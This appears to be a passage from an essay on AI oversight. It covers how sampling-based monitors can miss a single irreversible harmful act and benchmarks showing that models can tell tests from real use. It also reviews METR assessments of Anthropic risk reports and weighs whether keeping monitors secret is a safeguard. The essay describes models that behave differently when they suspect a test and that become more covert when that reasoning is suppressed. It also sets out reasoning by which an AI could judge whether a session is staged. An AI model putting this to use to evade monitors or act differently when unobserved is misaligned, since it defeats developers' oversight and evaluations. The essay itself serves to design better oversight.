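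These figures are much less reassuring if the AI doesn't need to test. An AI that intends a single harmful act has a 95 per cent chance that the act falls in a session nobody examines, whether or not it knows the sampling rate. Sampling therefore works best against harm that takes many steps or can be undone. Irreversible acts need to be checked every time, before they take effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which seems right for this reason.

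A monitor can also miss something because of its own faults, as Anthropic's hurried first search did. Anyone who claims that an AI will evade a monitor should explain how the AI would learn what each row of the table requires, or why it doesn't need to. Some plans require little of this knowledge, just as the thief who keeps the air cool doesn't need to know the alarm's exact setting.

### Recognising a test

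Developers often test a model by putting it in an invented situation and watching what it does. The model can't directly see whether a situation is a test, but in this case it can get evidence from passive cues, because tests and real use tend to read differently.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROC, which is the probability that a random test scores higher than a random piece of real use, counting ties as half, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. In an earlier benchmark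 by Needham and colleagues (2025), with 1,000 records from 61 sources, the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 where the AI was working as an agent.

Such scores depend on details of the method. Li and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real use came from which model had written the AI's side of the conversation. All the models tended to rate Claude's conversations as more realistic than the others. Without a correction for this, a benchmark could count recognising the author as recognising a test. Li and colleagues partly correct for it.

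The benchmark also asks models directly whether they are being tested, whereas a model at work has to raise the question itself. Recent system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, report how often this happens. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the share of cases in which the model said it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

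How much a model gains from this ability depends on how common tests are. Suppose it can pick out 80 per cent of tests while wrongly suspecting 20 per cent of real sessions, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. If one session in a thousand is a test, a session that looks like a test has only a 0.4 per cent chance of being one:

0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.004

Tests make up a larger share of the sessions that offer a chance to do serious harm, because developers stage many of them and they seldom arise in real use. If nine in ten of these sessions are tests, one that looks like a test has a 97 per cent probability of being one, and one that looks real still has a 69 per cent probability of being a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, accepts that some recognition may be unavoidable, because the task itself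 reveals that it is a test. This spoils the test as a measurement but gives the owner some protection, because an AI that has to assume most such opportunities are staged has a reason to behave well in the real ones.

The owner can remove other cues. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests in which the new model continues real conversations, with the users' identities removed. Models suspect a test in these about as often as they do in ordinary traffic. If the opening is an exact copy of a real conversation, a model can't tell from the opening alone that it is being tested. The owner still has to avoid favouring alarming conversations when choosing which to copy, because that selection would itself be a cue.

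Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the mixed evidence. One group found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Another found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. But *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behaviour, so at least some models behave better because they suspect a test.

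### The developer is an observer too

A developer who watches a model faces the same limits as an AI that watches a store, and can't distinguish two models that behave differently only in situations the tests never produce. A model that recognises tests makes this worse, because the test results won't include anything it does only in real use.

In March, the evaluation group METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was that the model might have recognised when it was being tested, which would weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are weak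 evidence about conditions that have not arisen.

In a later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against the company's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

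Limited capability is the least durable reason an AI might fail to work out a defence, because the next model may not have the same limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. A developer that relies on its models being unable to do something may therefore not know when they become able to do it.

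### Is secrecy a safeguard?

The owner of a monitor should not rely on keeping everything about it secret, even though an AI can't infer a setting that leaves no trace in its record. This follows from Kerckhoffs's principle, and the case for the principle is stronger when the adversary is an AI that the owner employs. The AI may read the staff's messages, work on their software and train on what they publish, so the owner should expect it to learn the design eventually, and may not find out when it does.

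An owner can judge how much a monitor depends on secrecy by giving testers its complete design and measuring how much misconduct it still catches. Suppose it catches 97 per cent when the testers know nothing about the design and 90 per cent when they know everything. Secrecy then cuts the misses from 10 per cent to 3, which is well worth having, but the monitor still catches most misconduct without it. If the monitor catches only 20 per cent when the testers know the design, secrecy is most of the defence, and the owner needs a better monitor.

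Secrets work best as an extra layer when they are short, random and easy to replace. Examples are the list of sessions the monitor will examine tomorrow and a threshold that the owner redraws every week. Neither can be in last year's training text, and an AI that learns one of them loses the advantage at the next draw. Hiding the monitor's existence gains little, because developers mostly announce it anyway and an adversary with something to lose is more cautious if it knows it may be watched.

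The contents of future tests are also worth hiding. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses cases where a model recognises a published test and looks up the answers, so its score partly measures how well it searches the web. An owner can publish how the tests work and what they found while keeping the next set of questions private.

Even when secrecy works, it also keeps out people who might find faults. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep the information from competitors rather than from an AI, but redaction for either purpose leaves the public unable to check the conclusions.

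Confidential review avoids part of this drawback. For its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages withheld from the public. In the October review, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who had only the published report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.
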